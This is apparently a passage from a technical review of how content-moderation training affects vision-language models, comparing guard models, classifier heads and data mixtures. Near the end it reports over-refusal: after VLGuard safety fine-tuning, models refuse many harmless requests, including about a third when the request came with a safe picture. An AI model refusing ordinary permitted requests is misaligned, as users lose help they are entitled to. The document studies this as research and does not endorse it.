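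Xuanwu's test items came from Hello Group's own moderation work, and the general model InternVL 3.5 2B had never trained on the company's definitions. InternVL's 8% recall on "high-risk" content probably reflects its unfamiliarity with those definitions as well as a lack of skill. Zhang and colleagues warn in the model card that Xuanwu may not behave the same way on other platforms or in other jurisdictions.

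The larger problem is that each category's score measures only recall. The finished model missed a fifth of the vulgar items, so it doesn't just answer yes to everything, but the table doesn't show how often it would label harmless posts as advertising or illegal. If the model wrongly answered yes for only 5% of allowed posts on each of the six violation questions, and the errors were independent, it would flag about 26% of allowed posts at least once.

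The high recall on normal posts is somewhat reassuring, but a score of 99.95% is impossible on the test set as described, because one miss among 893 items would give 99.89% and no misses would give 100%. The team may have used a larger set for this question or averaged several results.

### Comparison with InternVL 3.5

InternVL 3.5 2B, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, has the same image encoder and language model as Xuanwu. *InternVL3.5* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports about 116 million examples in pre-training and 56 million in SFT, six to seven times as many as Xuanwu had at each stage. If a model trained on less data, much of it for moderation, could match InternVL, that would be good evidence that moderation training does little harm to general capability.

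In the evaluation by Zhang and colleagues, Xuanwu scored higher on six of the seven multimodal tests, averaging 67.90 against 64.27. It scored lower on MMMU, with 48.11 against 50.51. The text results were closer.

| Text test | Xuanwu after pre-training | Xuanwu after mid-training | Finished Xuanwu | InternVL 3.5 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 46.69 | 70.50 | 76.35 | 69.88 |
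| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 21.72 | 24.75 | 32.83 | 34.34 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 77.41 | 78.92 | 73.92 | 74.07 |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 57.10 | 63.59 | 62.94 | 65.51 |
| C-Eval (exam questions in Chinese) | 60.43 | 60.57 | 62.18 | 63.66 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 58.15 | 58.73 | 59.68 | 62.85 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 36.54 | 36.24 | 41.10 | 43.98 |
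| HumanEval (programming) | 62.20 | 62.80 | 65.85 | 67.07 |
| MBPP (programming) | 47.40 | 49.20 | 50.60 | 49.80 |
| Average | 51.96 | 56.14 | 58.38 | 59.02 |

Xuanwu scores lower on seven of the nine tests, but its high IFEval score keeps the gap between the averages to 0.6 points. Without IFEval, the gap is 1.5 points. The differences on HumanEval (two problems out of 164) and GPQA Diamond (three questions out of 198) are trivial. The deficits of about 3 points on MMLU, BBH and MATH are harder to dismiss, because each of those tests has thousands of questions.

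Zhang and colleagues describe a much larger decline on C-Eval, where Xuanwu scored 10.94 points lower than the older InternVL 3.0 2B, which scored 73.12. Xuanwu scored only 1.48 points lower than InternVL 3.5.

The Xuanwu paper attributes the text deficits partly to mid-training, suggesting that the business data displaced some academic knowledge, and also mentions answers in the wrong format. But its scores for each training stage suggest an earlier cause. After pre-training, before the main block of moderation data, Xuanwu's text average was already 6.3 points below that of InternVL's pre-training checkpoint. During mid-training, MMLU rose by 6.5 points, BBH and C-Eval rose slightly, and MATH fell by only 0.3.

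Xuanwu's pre-training is a more likely cause. Text-only data made up about 27% of its raw examples, close to InternVL's 29%, so a shortage of text relative to images doesn't explain the difference. But Xuanwu used much less data in total, and its learning rate of $10^{-3}$ is very high for updating a whole language model. Training at that rate may have erased some of what Qwen3 had learnt. On this point, Xuanwu's developers blame moderation data more than the evidence supports.

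The multimodal lead is less secure than it looks, because InternVL's developers published higher scores for their own model.

| Test | InternVL 3.5 2B, measured by Zhang and colleagues | InternVL 3.5 2B, measured by its developers | Finished Xuanwu |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 50.51 | 59.0 | 48.11 |
| MathVista | 60.30 | 71.8 | 68.40 |
| Average of the seven multimodal tests | 64.27 | 68.7 | 67.90 |

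By the developers' figures, Xuanwu scores slightly below InternVL on average. Before RL, the InternVL model scored 53.0 on MMMU and 60.8 on MathVista, close to Zhang and colleagues' figures. They may have tested that earlier version, or their prompts may have led the model to reason less. The two evaluations differ even more on MATH, where the developers report 85.5 and Zhang and colleagues report 43.98.

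This doesn't mean that moderation data made Xuanwu a worse general model. InternVL's developers used RL to improve reasoning, while Xuanwu's RL targeted spam. Trade-offs also occur without any moderation data. Wang, Gao and colleagues found that their work on text and reasoning slightly impaired InternVL's multimodal understanding. The comparison shows that Xuanwu is a respectable general model for its size, but the two models differ in too many ways to tell how much general capability, if any, Xuanwu lost through training on moderation data.

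### The missing control runs

To measure any loss of general capability from the business data, the team would have had to repeat mid-training without it. Two versions of this control would be useful. One would keep the same 1.9 million general examples and drop the rest, to show whether the moderation data interferes with general learning. The other would replace the business data with more general data, to show what the model could have learnt in the same training time. Xuanwu's multimodal average stayed level during mid-training, but it might have risen by two or three points in either control.

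These control runs would have needed little compute. Xuanwu's full training took about 3,500 GPU hours, and mid-training accounted for 9% of the examples. If GPU hours were roughly proportional to the number of examples, the first control would have taken about 217 GPU hours and the second about 320, or at most five hours each on the team's 64 GPUs.

Zhang and colleagues also tested only one mixture at each stage, and they added the instruction examples at the same time as the moderation data. The gain on IFEval could therefore hide a loss caused by the moderation data. For example, if the instruction data alone would have raised the score by 30 points and the moderation data lowered it by 6, the published scores would be the same.

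The first checkpoint is also an imperfect baseline. Its pre-training data included Hateful Memes and Memotion, two datasets of labelled memes, and the company's data pipeline drew partly on its own feeds. This may be why moderation recall was already 57% before mid-training, compared with 30% for InternVL's pre-training checkpoint. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding much more moderation data to a model that had probably already been trained on some.

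Wu and colleagues ran much smaller experiments that come closer to a controlled comparison. LLaVA-1.5 did slightly better on open-ended questions when its instruction mixture included moderation data than when it didn't. This is only one test of general capability, but the result points in the same direction as Xuanwu's.

### Moderation data in other developers' models

TikTok has taken a similar approach with a model that handles sound as well as images and text. *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes about 200,000 hours of labelled audio from the company's videos and live streams. The audio set covers seven tasks, including identifying harmful content, transcription, translation and summarising speech. The last stage of general training mixes audio, images, text and audio-visual instructions, partly to preserve the original VLM's abilities.

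TikTok treats recognising harm as one of the skills of a general model. After training on the general mixture, it fine-tunes the model for moderation, with two passes through the data at half the earlier learning rate. The deployed moderator is therefore a more specialised version, which doesn't need to keep every general ability to do its job.

Training on a mixture of data can also improve one skill while weakening another, as the TikTok results show. During the last general stage, accuracy on MMAU, a test of audio understanding, rose from 34.2% to 71.0%, but the error rate in multilingual speech recognition also rose, from 29.3% to 34.9%. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model could often infer the answer from images or other context, so training no longer rewarded it for recognizing every word.

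They tried to prevent this by first training the model to continue a transcript from the preceding audio. This cut the speech error to 18.0%, but it rose again to 33.9% after the mixed stage. As far as anyone can tell, moderation data wasn't the cause, but the result shows that a broad mixture can improve a model overall while damaging one skill, and that a general average might not reveal the damage.

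Another TikTok team left general data out of the training mixture. In *Reasoning-Enhanced Domain-Adaptive Pretraining of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built 920,000 examples from videos labelled for three problems: sexually suggestive content, unoriginal content and fake engagement. The examples were captions, questions about the moderation guidelines and step-by-step verdicts. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL, and also tested them on shocking graphic content, which was not in the training data.

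With the best training schedule, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on this new problem rose from 71.2% to 77.2%. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 74.9% to 73.9% on the same schedule, and to 72.1% when all the examples were mixed from the start. The test had only about 1,000 videos, so Qwen's losses could be due to chance. But they give little support to the team's claim of strong generalisation to unseen problems, and they suggest that training on varied moderation tasks is not a reliable substitute for training on general data, even when the new task is also moderation.

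## The view that moderation belongs in a separate model or head

Mixing in general data lets a single set of weights handle both moderation and general tasks. Developers can also avoid the trade-off by leaving the general model unchanged and training a separate component to moderate. Some train a guard model, which has its own weights. Others add a head, a small classifier that turns the general model's internal vectors into a moderation decision without changing how the model generates text.

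The argument for a guard model needs little experimental evidence. If the general model's weights don't change, neither do its answers to geometry questions. The guard may forget general skills, but this does little harm because nobody asks it general questions. The developer can also retrain the guard whenever the policy changes, without retesting the general model. However, the developer has to train and run a second model. The argument also assumes that a model can lose much of its general ability and still moderate well, which is less obvious.

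### Dedicated guard models

Developers usually make a guard by fine-tuning an ordinary VLM on verdicts. Later papers often compare their guards with LlavaGuard, Meta's Llama Guard 4 and Google's ShieldGemma 2. Three more guards appeared in 2026. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA guard that works in 12 languages. *SingGuard* (2026) presents a guard from Ant Group that checks content against whatever rules its prompt contains. In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained SafeAtlas Guard to rate content on a five-level risk scale. All three guards judge users' requests to AI assistants and the assistants' replies, as well as images.

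| Guard model | Starting point | Training data | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard (7B) | LLaVA-OneVision | 4,571 examples with verdicts and rationales | JSON record with rating, category and rationale |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | Llama 4 Scout, cut down in size | Text and images with safety labels | Safe or unsafe, with the violated categories |
| ShieldGemma 2 (4B) | Gemma 3 4B | Images with safety labels, many of them synthetic | Yes or no for each of three policies: sexual, dangerous and violent content |
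| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator (4B) | Gemma 3 4B | Human-labelled photographs, text safety data, harmless documents, custom policies and synthetic attacks | Safe or unsafe, with optional categories and reasoning |
| SingGuard (2B and 8B) | Probably Qwen3-VL | About 2.5 million text and 600,000 multimodal examples | Safe or unsafe and the broken rule, with optional reasoning |
| SafeAtlas Guard (2B, 4B and 8B) | Qwen3-VL | 1.5 million examples | One of five risk levels, a harm category and a score from 0 to 100 |

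The developers' evaluations provide little evidence about general capability. The main comparison in *SingGuard* uses 35 datasets, all for testing guards, and the 11 outside tests of SafeAtlas Guard all measure how well it identifies unsafe content. Singh and colleagues ran Nemotron on MMMU and on two tests of documents and diagrams, DocVQA and AI2D, but they only counted how often it called harmless inputs unsafe and did not score its answers to the questions. The average was 3.0%, compared with 2.6% for Llama Guard 4, and most of the errors came from DocVQA. It is therefore unknown whether guards trained on a million or more examples lose as much general capability as QwenGuard did.

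Nemotron's training data includes ordinary charts, diagrams and documents. This is not replay in the usual sense, because the target for a chart is the verdict "safe" rather than the answer to a question about the chart. Such examples reduce false alarms but give the model no practice in reading values off an axis.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues ran many guards on the same tests. The scores below are F1 on unsafe content. VLGuard is a dataset of images paired with requests. Piao and colleagues trained SafeGuard-VL with RL, and it kept its general scores.

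| Model | LlavaGuard's test | VLGuard | Average of seven multimodal tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard-v1.2-7B | 75.6 | 36.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 18.3 | 63.9 | 45.1 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 43.0 | 88.2 | 69.8 |
| SafeGuard-VL-7B | 57.7 | 45.3 | 60.5 |
| SafeAtlas Guard-8B | 71.7 | 94.1 | 79.7 |

A specialised guard can therefore moderate much better than a model that kept its general ability, although much of SafeAtlas Guard's 19-point lead over SafeGuard-VL probably comes from its far larger dataset. The comparison also somewhat favours SafeAtlas Guard, because its developers set its decision thresholds on the tests' own validation data where they could and calibrated their labels on validation data from two of the test families.

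Specialisation alone doesn't make a guard reliable. LlavaGuard scored highest on its own test and lowest on VLGuard, while Nemotron scored twice as high on VLGuard as on LlavaGuard's test. This is partly because the tests define harm differently and cover different tasks. LlavaGuard's test is about whether images are harmful, while VLGuard also includes harmful requests about harmless images. Using a separate model keeps moderation training from affecting the general model, but the separate model can still overfit to one set of definitions.

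SafeAtlas Guard also has heads of its own. The team updated all of Qwen3-VL's weights in one pass through the data, then froze them and trained small classifiers on top. One head gives each risk level $\ell$ a probability $p(\ell)$, from which the guard computes a risk score:

$$s = 100 \times \frac{\mu - 1}{4}, \qquad \mu = \sum_{\ell=1}^{5} \ell\, p(\ell)$$

If the probabilities for levels 1 to 5 are 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.25, the expected level $\mu$ is 3.7 and the score is 67.5. A platform can then choose its own threshold for removing a post.

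Three other heads were trained to reproduce the verdicts of three older guard models, and in the 8-billion-parameter version they matched those verdicts in 81% to 90% of cases. So one frozen backbone can serve several moderation standards at once. But this was an easy case, because the team had already trained the backbone on labels derived from the same three models' verdicts.

### TikTok's cascade

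Running a VLM on every upload is expensive, whether or not it is a dedicated guard. To reduce this cost, TikTok puts a cheap filter called a router in front of the VLM, as Wang and colleagues describe in *Filter-And-Refine*. The router converts each new video into a vector and passes the video on only if it resembles one in a bank of known high-risk videos. Staff can add examples of a new problem to the bank without retraining anything. The VLM, a version of LLaVA built on the language model Mistral-7B, then gives a yes-or-no verdict on the remaining videos.

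The router removed 97.5% of the traffic. On a sample of 50,000 videos that had passed the router, the fine-tuned VLM reached an F1 of 61.29, compared with 36.81 for a conventional multimodal classifier. In live experiments on 12 kinds of violation, automatic moderation actions rose by 41% and precision improved by 19%.

The paper reports that the cascade uses 1.5% of the compute needed to run the VLM on every video. This is hard to reconcile with the VLM processing 2.5% of the videos, which should take about 2.5% of that compute before the router is counted. The two numbers probably come from different measurements. Either way, the saving is large enough to make a 7-billion-parameter moderator affordable on a platform with hundreds of millions of uploads a day.

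A cascade also limits how many violations the system can catch. The VLM never sees what the router discards, so the overall recall is

$$R = R_{\text{router}} \times R_{\text{VLM}}$$

If the router forwards 80% of violations to the VLM and the VLM catches 75% of those, the system catches 60%. TikTok's offline scores cover only videos the router had forwarded, so they leave out the violations it missed, a risk Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

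Even this specialised model was trained mostly on general data. Of the 300,000 training examples, a third carried moderation labels, a third were ordinary questions about images, and the rest were video captions. The team compared mixing all three from the start with saving the moderation examples for a separate final stage. The best F1 was 61.29 with the mixture and 60.98 with the separate stage. If the final stage caused forgetting, it barely affected moderation. The paper gives no scores for general capability.

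### RA-HMD: a classifier beside the language head

An assistant that has to moderate and converse might be cheaper to run with one backbone than with two models. The simplest way to separate the jobs is to freeze the VLM and train a classifier on its last hidden state $h$, the vector it normally uses to predict the next word. General answers can't change, because the training alters neither the backbone nor the path from $h$ to words. But the classifier can only use information that $h$ already contains.

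*Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents RA-HMD, a method that combines a separate classifier with limited changes to the backbone. The language head, the model's original final layer, turns $h$ into word probabilities. A new two-layer network, the projection layer, turns $h$ into a vector $g$ with 1,024 numbers, and a logistic regression classifier uses $g$ to estimate the probability $\hat{y}$ that the meme is hateful.

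In the first stage, LoRA adapts the language model while the projection layer and classifier train alongside it. The image encoder stays frozen. For a meme with label $y$ (1 if hateful, 0 if benign), the joint loss is

$$L_1 = \underbrace{-\log P_\theta(\text{correct word})}_{\text{language head}} + \underbrace{\big[-y\log\hat{y} - (1-y)\log(1-\hat{y})\big]}_{\text{classifier}}$$

where the correct word is "hateful" or "benign". Suppose that the meme is hateful, the language head gives "hateful" a probability of 0.7 and the classifier gives 0.6. The two terms are then 0.36 and 0.51, for a total of 0.87. Plain SFT uses only the first term.

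In the second stage, the whole VLM is frozen and only the projection layer and classifier train. The classifier keeps its term in the loss, and the other term becomes a contrastive one. For each meme, the method finds a similar meme with the same label, whose vector is $g^+$, and a similar one with the opposite label, $g^-$. It then minimises

$$L_{\text{CL}} = -\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(g,\,g^+)}}{e^{\text{sim}(g,\,g^+)} + e^{\text{sim}(g,\,g^-)}}$$

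where sim is the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. With similarities of 0.8 and 0.3, the loss is 0.47. If training moves them to 0.9 and −0.5, it drops to 0.22. This pulls hateful and benign memes apart even when they share a picture or a caption. Because the VLM no longer changes, the team could compute every $h$ once and store it, so the second stage took about ten minutes on one consumer graphics card.

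Mei and colleagues trained models on the 8,500 training memes of Hateful Memes, using LoRA with both RA-HMD and plain SFT. They then compared the resulting models on general benchmarks.

| Model | Hateful Memes accuracy | MMMU | SEED-Bench | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 54.2 | 40.2 | 72.7 | 60.4 |
| with plain SFT | 76.2 | 39.1 | 72.1 | 57.0 |
| with RA-HMD | 79.1 | 40.4 | 72.7 | 60.1 |
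| Qwen2-VL-7B | 63.2 | 49.3 | 76.4 | 62.4 |
| with plain SFT | 78.6 | 48.0 | 75.2 | 61.2 |
| with RA-HMD | 82.1 | 49.2 | 76.4 | 62.3 |

RA-HMD moderated better than SFT at both model sizes and lost no more than 0.3 points on any general test. SFT lowered all six general scores, but only slightly. The drops on MMMU amount to about 12 to 14 questions each and would be weak evidence alone. The 3.4-point drop on GQA is stronger evidence because that test has more than 12,000 questions. All of these losses are much smaller than QwenGuard's, even though the memes had only one-word labels and the training included no general data. Training on bare moderation labels therefore does not always do severe damage to a model's general capability, at least with LoRA and a dataset of this size.

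It is less clear why RA-HMD preserved general ability better than SFT did. RA-HMD's first stage changes the language model through LoRA, as SFT does, and its second stage doesn't change it. The only difference that can affect general answers is therefore the classifier's term in the first-stage loss. Mei and colleagues argue that keeping the language loss protects the model's writing, but SFT has that loss too. The extra term may let the model learn the task with smaller changes to its weights, but Mei and colleagues didn't measure those changes.

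Their explanation works better for an earlier, failed design that applied contrastive learning directly to the final token's vector, without a projection layer. Qwen2-VL-7B still reached about 77% accuracy on Hateful Memes, but it could no longer write coherent text. The language head had been trained on vectors arranged for predicting words, and the new training rearranged them to separate hateful memes from benign ones. The projection layer prevents this by giving the classifier a separate vector, which training can rearrange instead.

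The model in the failed design scored well on moderation but completely lost its language ability, which a developer who tested only the classifier would not have noticed. RA-HMD, by contrast, could still generate explanations for its classifications after the first stage. GPT-4o-mini compared these explanations with the SFT model's, using human-written ones as a reference, and rated RA-HMD's better in 61.5% of cases and the SFT model's better in 24.7%.

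An ablation on Qwen2-VL-7B also measures the accuracy lost by freezing the entire backbone. HarMeme is a smaller dataset of memes about COVID-19.

| Training | Language model changed? | Hateful Memes accuracy | HarMeme accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 63.2 | 64.1 |
| RA-HMD, second stage only | No | 74.2 | 85.6 |
| Plain SFT | Yes | 78.6 | 85.9 |
| RA-HMD, first stage only | Yes | 81.4 | 86.2 |
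| RA-HMD, both stages | Yes | 82.1 | 88.1 |

Training only the second stage leaves the general model unchanged, so its general capability does not fall. On HarMeme, accuracy was 0.3 points lower than with SFT, a difference of one meme out of 354. On Hateful Memes, which includes near-identical harmless versions of many memes, it was 4.4 points lower than with SFT and 7.9 points lower than with full RA-HMD. The frozen model's vectors apparently contain enough information to recognise most of HarMeme's harmful memes about COVID-19, but less of the information needed to judge how a picture and a caption combine.

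RA-HMD also keeps most of its advantage without the separate classifier. After both training stages, the language head's one-word answers were 81.9% accurate on Hateful Memes, against 82.1% for the classifier. The classifier was useful mainly during training, as an extra source of feedback for the language model. RA-HMD is weaker evidence for separation than its design suggests, because its best results depend on changing the shared weights.

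### HoliSafe's Visual Guard Module

The classifier in *HoliSafe* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses a different part of the model, the language model's final-layer vectors for the image. Their Visual Guard Module pools these vectors into one, for example by averaging, and a two-layer network assigns the result to a category such as property crime, or to "safe". The model can then refuse a request and report the image's category with a probability. Lee and colleagues consider this better than a standalone guard because it needs only one large model and lets the assistant use what the module has learnt about harmful images.

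The module shares much more with the general model than a frozen-backbone classifier would, because the team trained it jointly with the image encoder, the projector and LoRA matrices in the language model. The 10,215 safety examples combined image labels with conversations in which the model should refuse or answer. About 10,000 ordinary instruction examples made up the other half of the mixture.

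The general results cover six base models. VizWiz consists of questions blind people asked about their own photographs, and POPE tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture. The figures are changes in points after training.

| Base model | MMMU | VizWiz | MMStar | POPE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | −0.7 | +1.2 | +0.2 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | −0.6 | +0.9 | −0.1 | +1.1 | +0.3 |
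| Gemma 3 12B | −3.6 | −0.3 | +0.3 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −4.9 | +2.7 | −1.5 | −0.6 | −1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −0.7 | −0.1 | −4.2 | +0.3 | −1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | +1.8 | −2.7 | −0.1 | +0.3 | −0.1 |

Lee and colleagues call the drop in the averages negligible, which is fair for the two LLaVA models and the larger Qwen. But the averages don't show losses of 4 to 5 points on single tests. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma answered about 44 fewer of MMMU's 900 questions correctly, and the smaller Gemma's MMMU score also fell. LLaVA-1.5 had less to lose, since its MMMU score was about 35 before training. A method that looks harmless on an old, weak model may therefore do more harm to a stronger one.

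The experiments also can't show that the module limited the losses. The team varied the module's size and the amount of ordinary data but published no general scores for a model trained on the same mixture without the module. The ordinary examples and LoRA alone could explain the result.

The module classified 89% to 90% of the images in the team's own benchmark correctly, but it scored well below a dedicated guard across five image benchmarks, one of them HoliSafe's. *GuardReasoner-Omni* reports an average F1 of 56.75 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen version and 76.13 for GuardReasoner-VL, a guard of the same size.

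The module's placement may explain part of the gap. LLaVA and Qwen process their input from left to right, so if the image comes first, the vectors at the image positions can't reflect the text that follows. Two of the five benchmarks pair images with written requests, and the module would receive the same input for a harmless photograph of a chemistry set whatever the user asked about it. A classifier on the last token, as in RA-HMD, can use both the image and the text.

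### Guards that must read new policies

The main objection to separation is that moderation may require general ability. A guard with a fixed list of categories can work without following instructions well, but one that receives a new written policy with each request has to read the rules, notice the exceptions and apply them to a picture it has never seen. *SingGuard* explicitly defines the task as instruction following, and Singh and colleagues describe moderation under custom policies in the same terms. On this view, a separate guard model would still face the trade-off between moderation accuracy and general capability.

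Defenders of dedicated guards can reply that a guard needs only one kind of instruction following, which developers can train directly. Ant Group did this by labelling the same content under different policies. The team widened a rule, narrowed it or added an exemption, then relabelled the content. For instance, a photograph of wine at a family dinner might be safe under the default rules but unsafe under a rule against showing alcohol near children. If the training set includes both versions, the guard can't get both right by memorising the picture. The team also added irrelevant rules, reworded rules and changed their order and titles.

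The results partly support this reply. On tests with changing rules, SingGuard reached 74.2% accuracy, compared with 64.7% for the general model Qwen3-VL-8B. Specialised training therefore improved the guard's ability to apply new policies, the opposite of what happened to QwenGuard. NVIDIA's team trained Nemotron on policies from fields such as healthcare and finance, and the model averaged an F1 of 0.85 on custom policies, slightly above the best competing guard's 0.83. But SingGuard still got about a quarter of the cases wrong on the tests with changing rules.

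These guards may also depend on general abilities that their developers didn't measure. A model that can't read the chart in an advertisement will struggle to apply a rule against misleading financial claims. Some of the hateful memes that RA-HMD misclassified required fine visual detail or complex reasoning, which training on policy wording wouldn't teach. A guard can therefore lose some skills, such as programming, much more safely than others, such as reading text in images. Overall MMMU scores don't reliably show which of these skills a guard has kept.

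Reading the policy with care also takes time, which weakens one of the practical arguments for a small guard. SingGuard's hybrid mode limits the cost by writing out its reasoning only when it is unsure. It first computes its confidence in its initial verdict:

$$s = \frac{P(\text{initial verdict})}{P(\text{safe}) + P(\text{unsafe})}$$

If "safe" has a probability of 0.60 and "unsafe" 0.15, the confidence is 0.80. The guard would stop there if the threshold were 0.75, but would go on to check the rules one by one if it were 0.90. Longer reasoning doesn't always improve accuracy enough to justify the delay. Nemotron's average F1 on custom policies was 0.85 with or without it.

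A separate head has more trouble with new policies than a separate model does. The developer fixes its outputs during training, so it has the same inflexibility as the classifiers that platforms adopted VLMs to replace. A head could learn to use a policy in the prompt if it were trained on many policies, but the heads in RA-HMD and HoliSafe were not.

RA-HMD has a partial remedy that doesn't change any weights. Instead of using the classifier, it can take a vote among the 20 labelled memes whose vectors are closest to the new meme's. Hateful neighbours count as +1 and benign ones as −1, weighted by similarity. A platform can then change how the system moderates by editing the collection of labelled memes. When Mei and colleagues scattered black and white pixels over the test memes, the vote's accuracy fell from 81.8% to 76.6%. It rose to 78.4% after they added similarly altered memes to the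 collection.

The vote also helped most on unfamiliar memes. After training on HarMeme, it was 69.3% accurate on Hateful Memes when it used labelled examples from that dataset, compared with 64.3% for the language head and 55.4% for the separate classifier.

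## Whether the model loses ability or only stops answering

Whether a developer needs a separate guard or just more general data depends partly on why the model's benchmark score fell. A VLM that scores 20 points lower after moderation training may have become worse at seeing or reasoning, or it may be refusing to answer or answering in a form that the scoring software doesn't accept. Restoring lost ability probably takes a lot of general data. A format failure may need only a clearer prompt or a more tolerant scorer, and over-refusal calls for changes to the examples that taught the model to refuse.

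### Splitting the score

If a benchmark gives no credit for answers it can't read, the observed accuracy $A$ is

$$A = v \times a, \qquad v = 1 - f - r$$

Here $v$ is the share of answers that are valid, $a$ is the accuracy among valid answers, $f$ is the share in the wrong form and $r$ is the share that are refusals.

Suppose a model answers all 1,000 questions on a test and gets 600 right. After moderation training, it gives 700 valid answers, of which 420 are right. It answers another 200 questions in the wrong format and refuses the remaining 100. Its score drops from 60% to 42%, although it is still right in 60% of its valid answers. Another model with the same starting score might give 1,000 valid answers after training and also get 420 right. Both would score 42%, but only the second would clearly have become worse at the task.

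QwenGuard scored 12.05 on BLINK, against 54.66 for its presumed base model. If the base model's answers were all valid, and QwenGuard was just as accurate whenever it gave a valid answer, then

$$v = \frac{12.05}{54.66} \approx 0.22$$

So a valid-answer rate of about 22% would explain the whole fall. On the same assumption, the rate would be 65% on MMT-Bench, 80% on MMMU and 83% on RealWorldQA.

The assumption may well be false. A valid-answer rate of 40% and an accuracy of 30% among valid answers would give the same BLINK score, but would mean the model had lost almost half of its accuracy. The model could also have lost ability even if its accuracy among valid answers was unchanged, if it gave valid answers mainly to the easier questions.

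Chance accuracy gives a firmer limit on how many of QwenGuard's answers were valid. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) defines chance on a multiple-choice test as the average of $1/k$ over all questions, where $k$ is the number of options. On BLINK it is at least 25%. If QwenGuard's valid answers were at least as accurate as guesses, no more than 48% of its answers were valid. The true limit is lower because some questions have only two or three options, which raises chance. If chance were 35%, for example, the limit would be 34%. So QwenGuard probably failed to give a valid answer to at least half of the questions, whether or not its visual ability declined.

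A model that answers only with letters can still score below chance if it keeps choosing letters that aren't among the options. *The Cost of Language* (2026), which also tests models on BLINK, counts such letters as wrong. For example, a model that always answered D would get every two-option and three-option question wrong. QwenGuard is less likely to have done this, because its published answer to a multiple-choice question was a paragraph with no letter.

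### What counts as an answer

The result recorded for that paragraph, the safety report on a street scene, also depends on the scorer. A scorer that looks only for a letter would record a format failure. One that interprets the text would match the statement that no cars were approaching to the option "0" and record a valid but wrong answer.

Some scoring tools interpret the text of an answer. *MMBench* (2023) first searches the answer for an option letter by rule, then uses a language model to match the answer to an option. If the answer resembles none of the options, the language model returns a dummy option, "Z". The toolkit in *VLMEvalKit* (2024) also uses a language model when exact matching fails.

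How to interpret QwenGuard's low score depends on which scoring method was used. If the scorer accepted only letters, many of the rejected answers might have contained the right option in words. If it used a language model to identify the chosen option, most of QwenGuard's answers probably contained nothing that resembled an option. That would be a more serious failure to follow instructions, but it wouldn't prove that the model couldn't recognize what was in the picture.

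Format failures also affect models that have kept their general ability. Zhang and colleagues report that about 8% of Xuanwu's outputs didn't follow the required answer format, such as "ANSWER: A", so the scorer couldn't extract an answer. They give this as one reason for Xuanwu's lower scores on text-only tests.

The format failures could account for Xuanwu's whole deficit against InternVL 3.5. The corrected scores below are its scores divided by 0.92, which assumes that the failures affected 8% of its answers on every test and that it would have done as well on those questions as on the rest.

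| Text test | Xuanwu, published | Xuanwu, corrected | InternVL 3.5 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 62.94 | 68.4 | 65.51 |
| C-Eval | 62.18 | 67.6 | 63.66 |
| BBH | 59.68 | 64.9 | 62.85 |
| MATH | 41.10 | 44.7 | 43.98 |

This correction favors Xuanwu, because InternVL presumably also had some format failures, and models may be more likely to break the format on hard questions. Still, a correction only about half as large would close most of the gap.

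It is unclear why Xuanwu had this problem, given that its instruction-following score on IFEval rose at every published stage. The last training step may have contributed. A third of its reward was for putting spam verdicts into a fixed structure, and the step included no general questions that required another format.

### Refusals after training on VLGuard

The best evidence on refusals comes from VLGuard, whose training set has about 2,000 unsafe examples and 1,000 harmless ones. The answers to the unsafe examples are mostly short refusals that begin "I'm sorry". In *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of using this data for an extra stage of SFT on a finished model. The table gives scores before and after that stage.

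| Model | MMStar | MMMU | MMT-Bench, multi-image tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 34.13 → 31.06 | 36.44 → 33.00 | 50.46 → 44.96 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 58.53 → 51.47 | 51.00 → 41.56 | 62.90 → 45.79 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 62.87 → 61.73 | 54.33 → 52.67 | 60.70 → 58.68 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 69.80 → 49.07 | 61.33 → 43.56 | 61.30 → 40.77 |

The losses range from 1 point to 21. On the multi-image tasks, Qwen2-VL lost 17 points and InternVL2.5 only 2. This gap may come from different training settings rather than the base models, because Ding and colleagues trained InternVL2.5 themselves but downloaded the tuned Qwen2-VL from another research group. MiMo, a reasoning model, lost about 20 points on every test, even though each of its training answers included an added written thought process.

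For the first three models, the losses grew with the number of images per question. MMStar uses single images, MMMU has some questions with several, and the MMT-Bench subset consists entirely of multi-image tasks. BLINK also includes questions with several images, whereas LlavaGuard's examples have one each. That difference might partly explain why QwenGuard did much worse on BLINK than on its other tests, although nobody has checked.

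Ding and colleagues read the failed answers and found that most began with "I'm sorry". They don't give a count, but even a bare majority could explain Qwen2-VL's entire fall from 62.90 to 45.79 on the multi-image questions. The model failed 54% of these questions after training, so if just over half of the failures were refusals, it refused about 27% of the questions. That refusal rate would lower its score by about that much, provided that it was as accurate as before on the rest.

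To test whether images trigger the refusals, the team used harmless requests from MSSBench, a benchmark that pairs the same request with pictures that make it safe or risky. They gave the models each request with its safe picture, with a blank white image, and with no image. The table shows the share of requests the models refused after VLGuard training.

| Input | Qwen2-VL-7B | InternVL2.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
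| Request with its safe picture | 32.57% | 42.50% |
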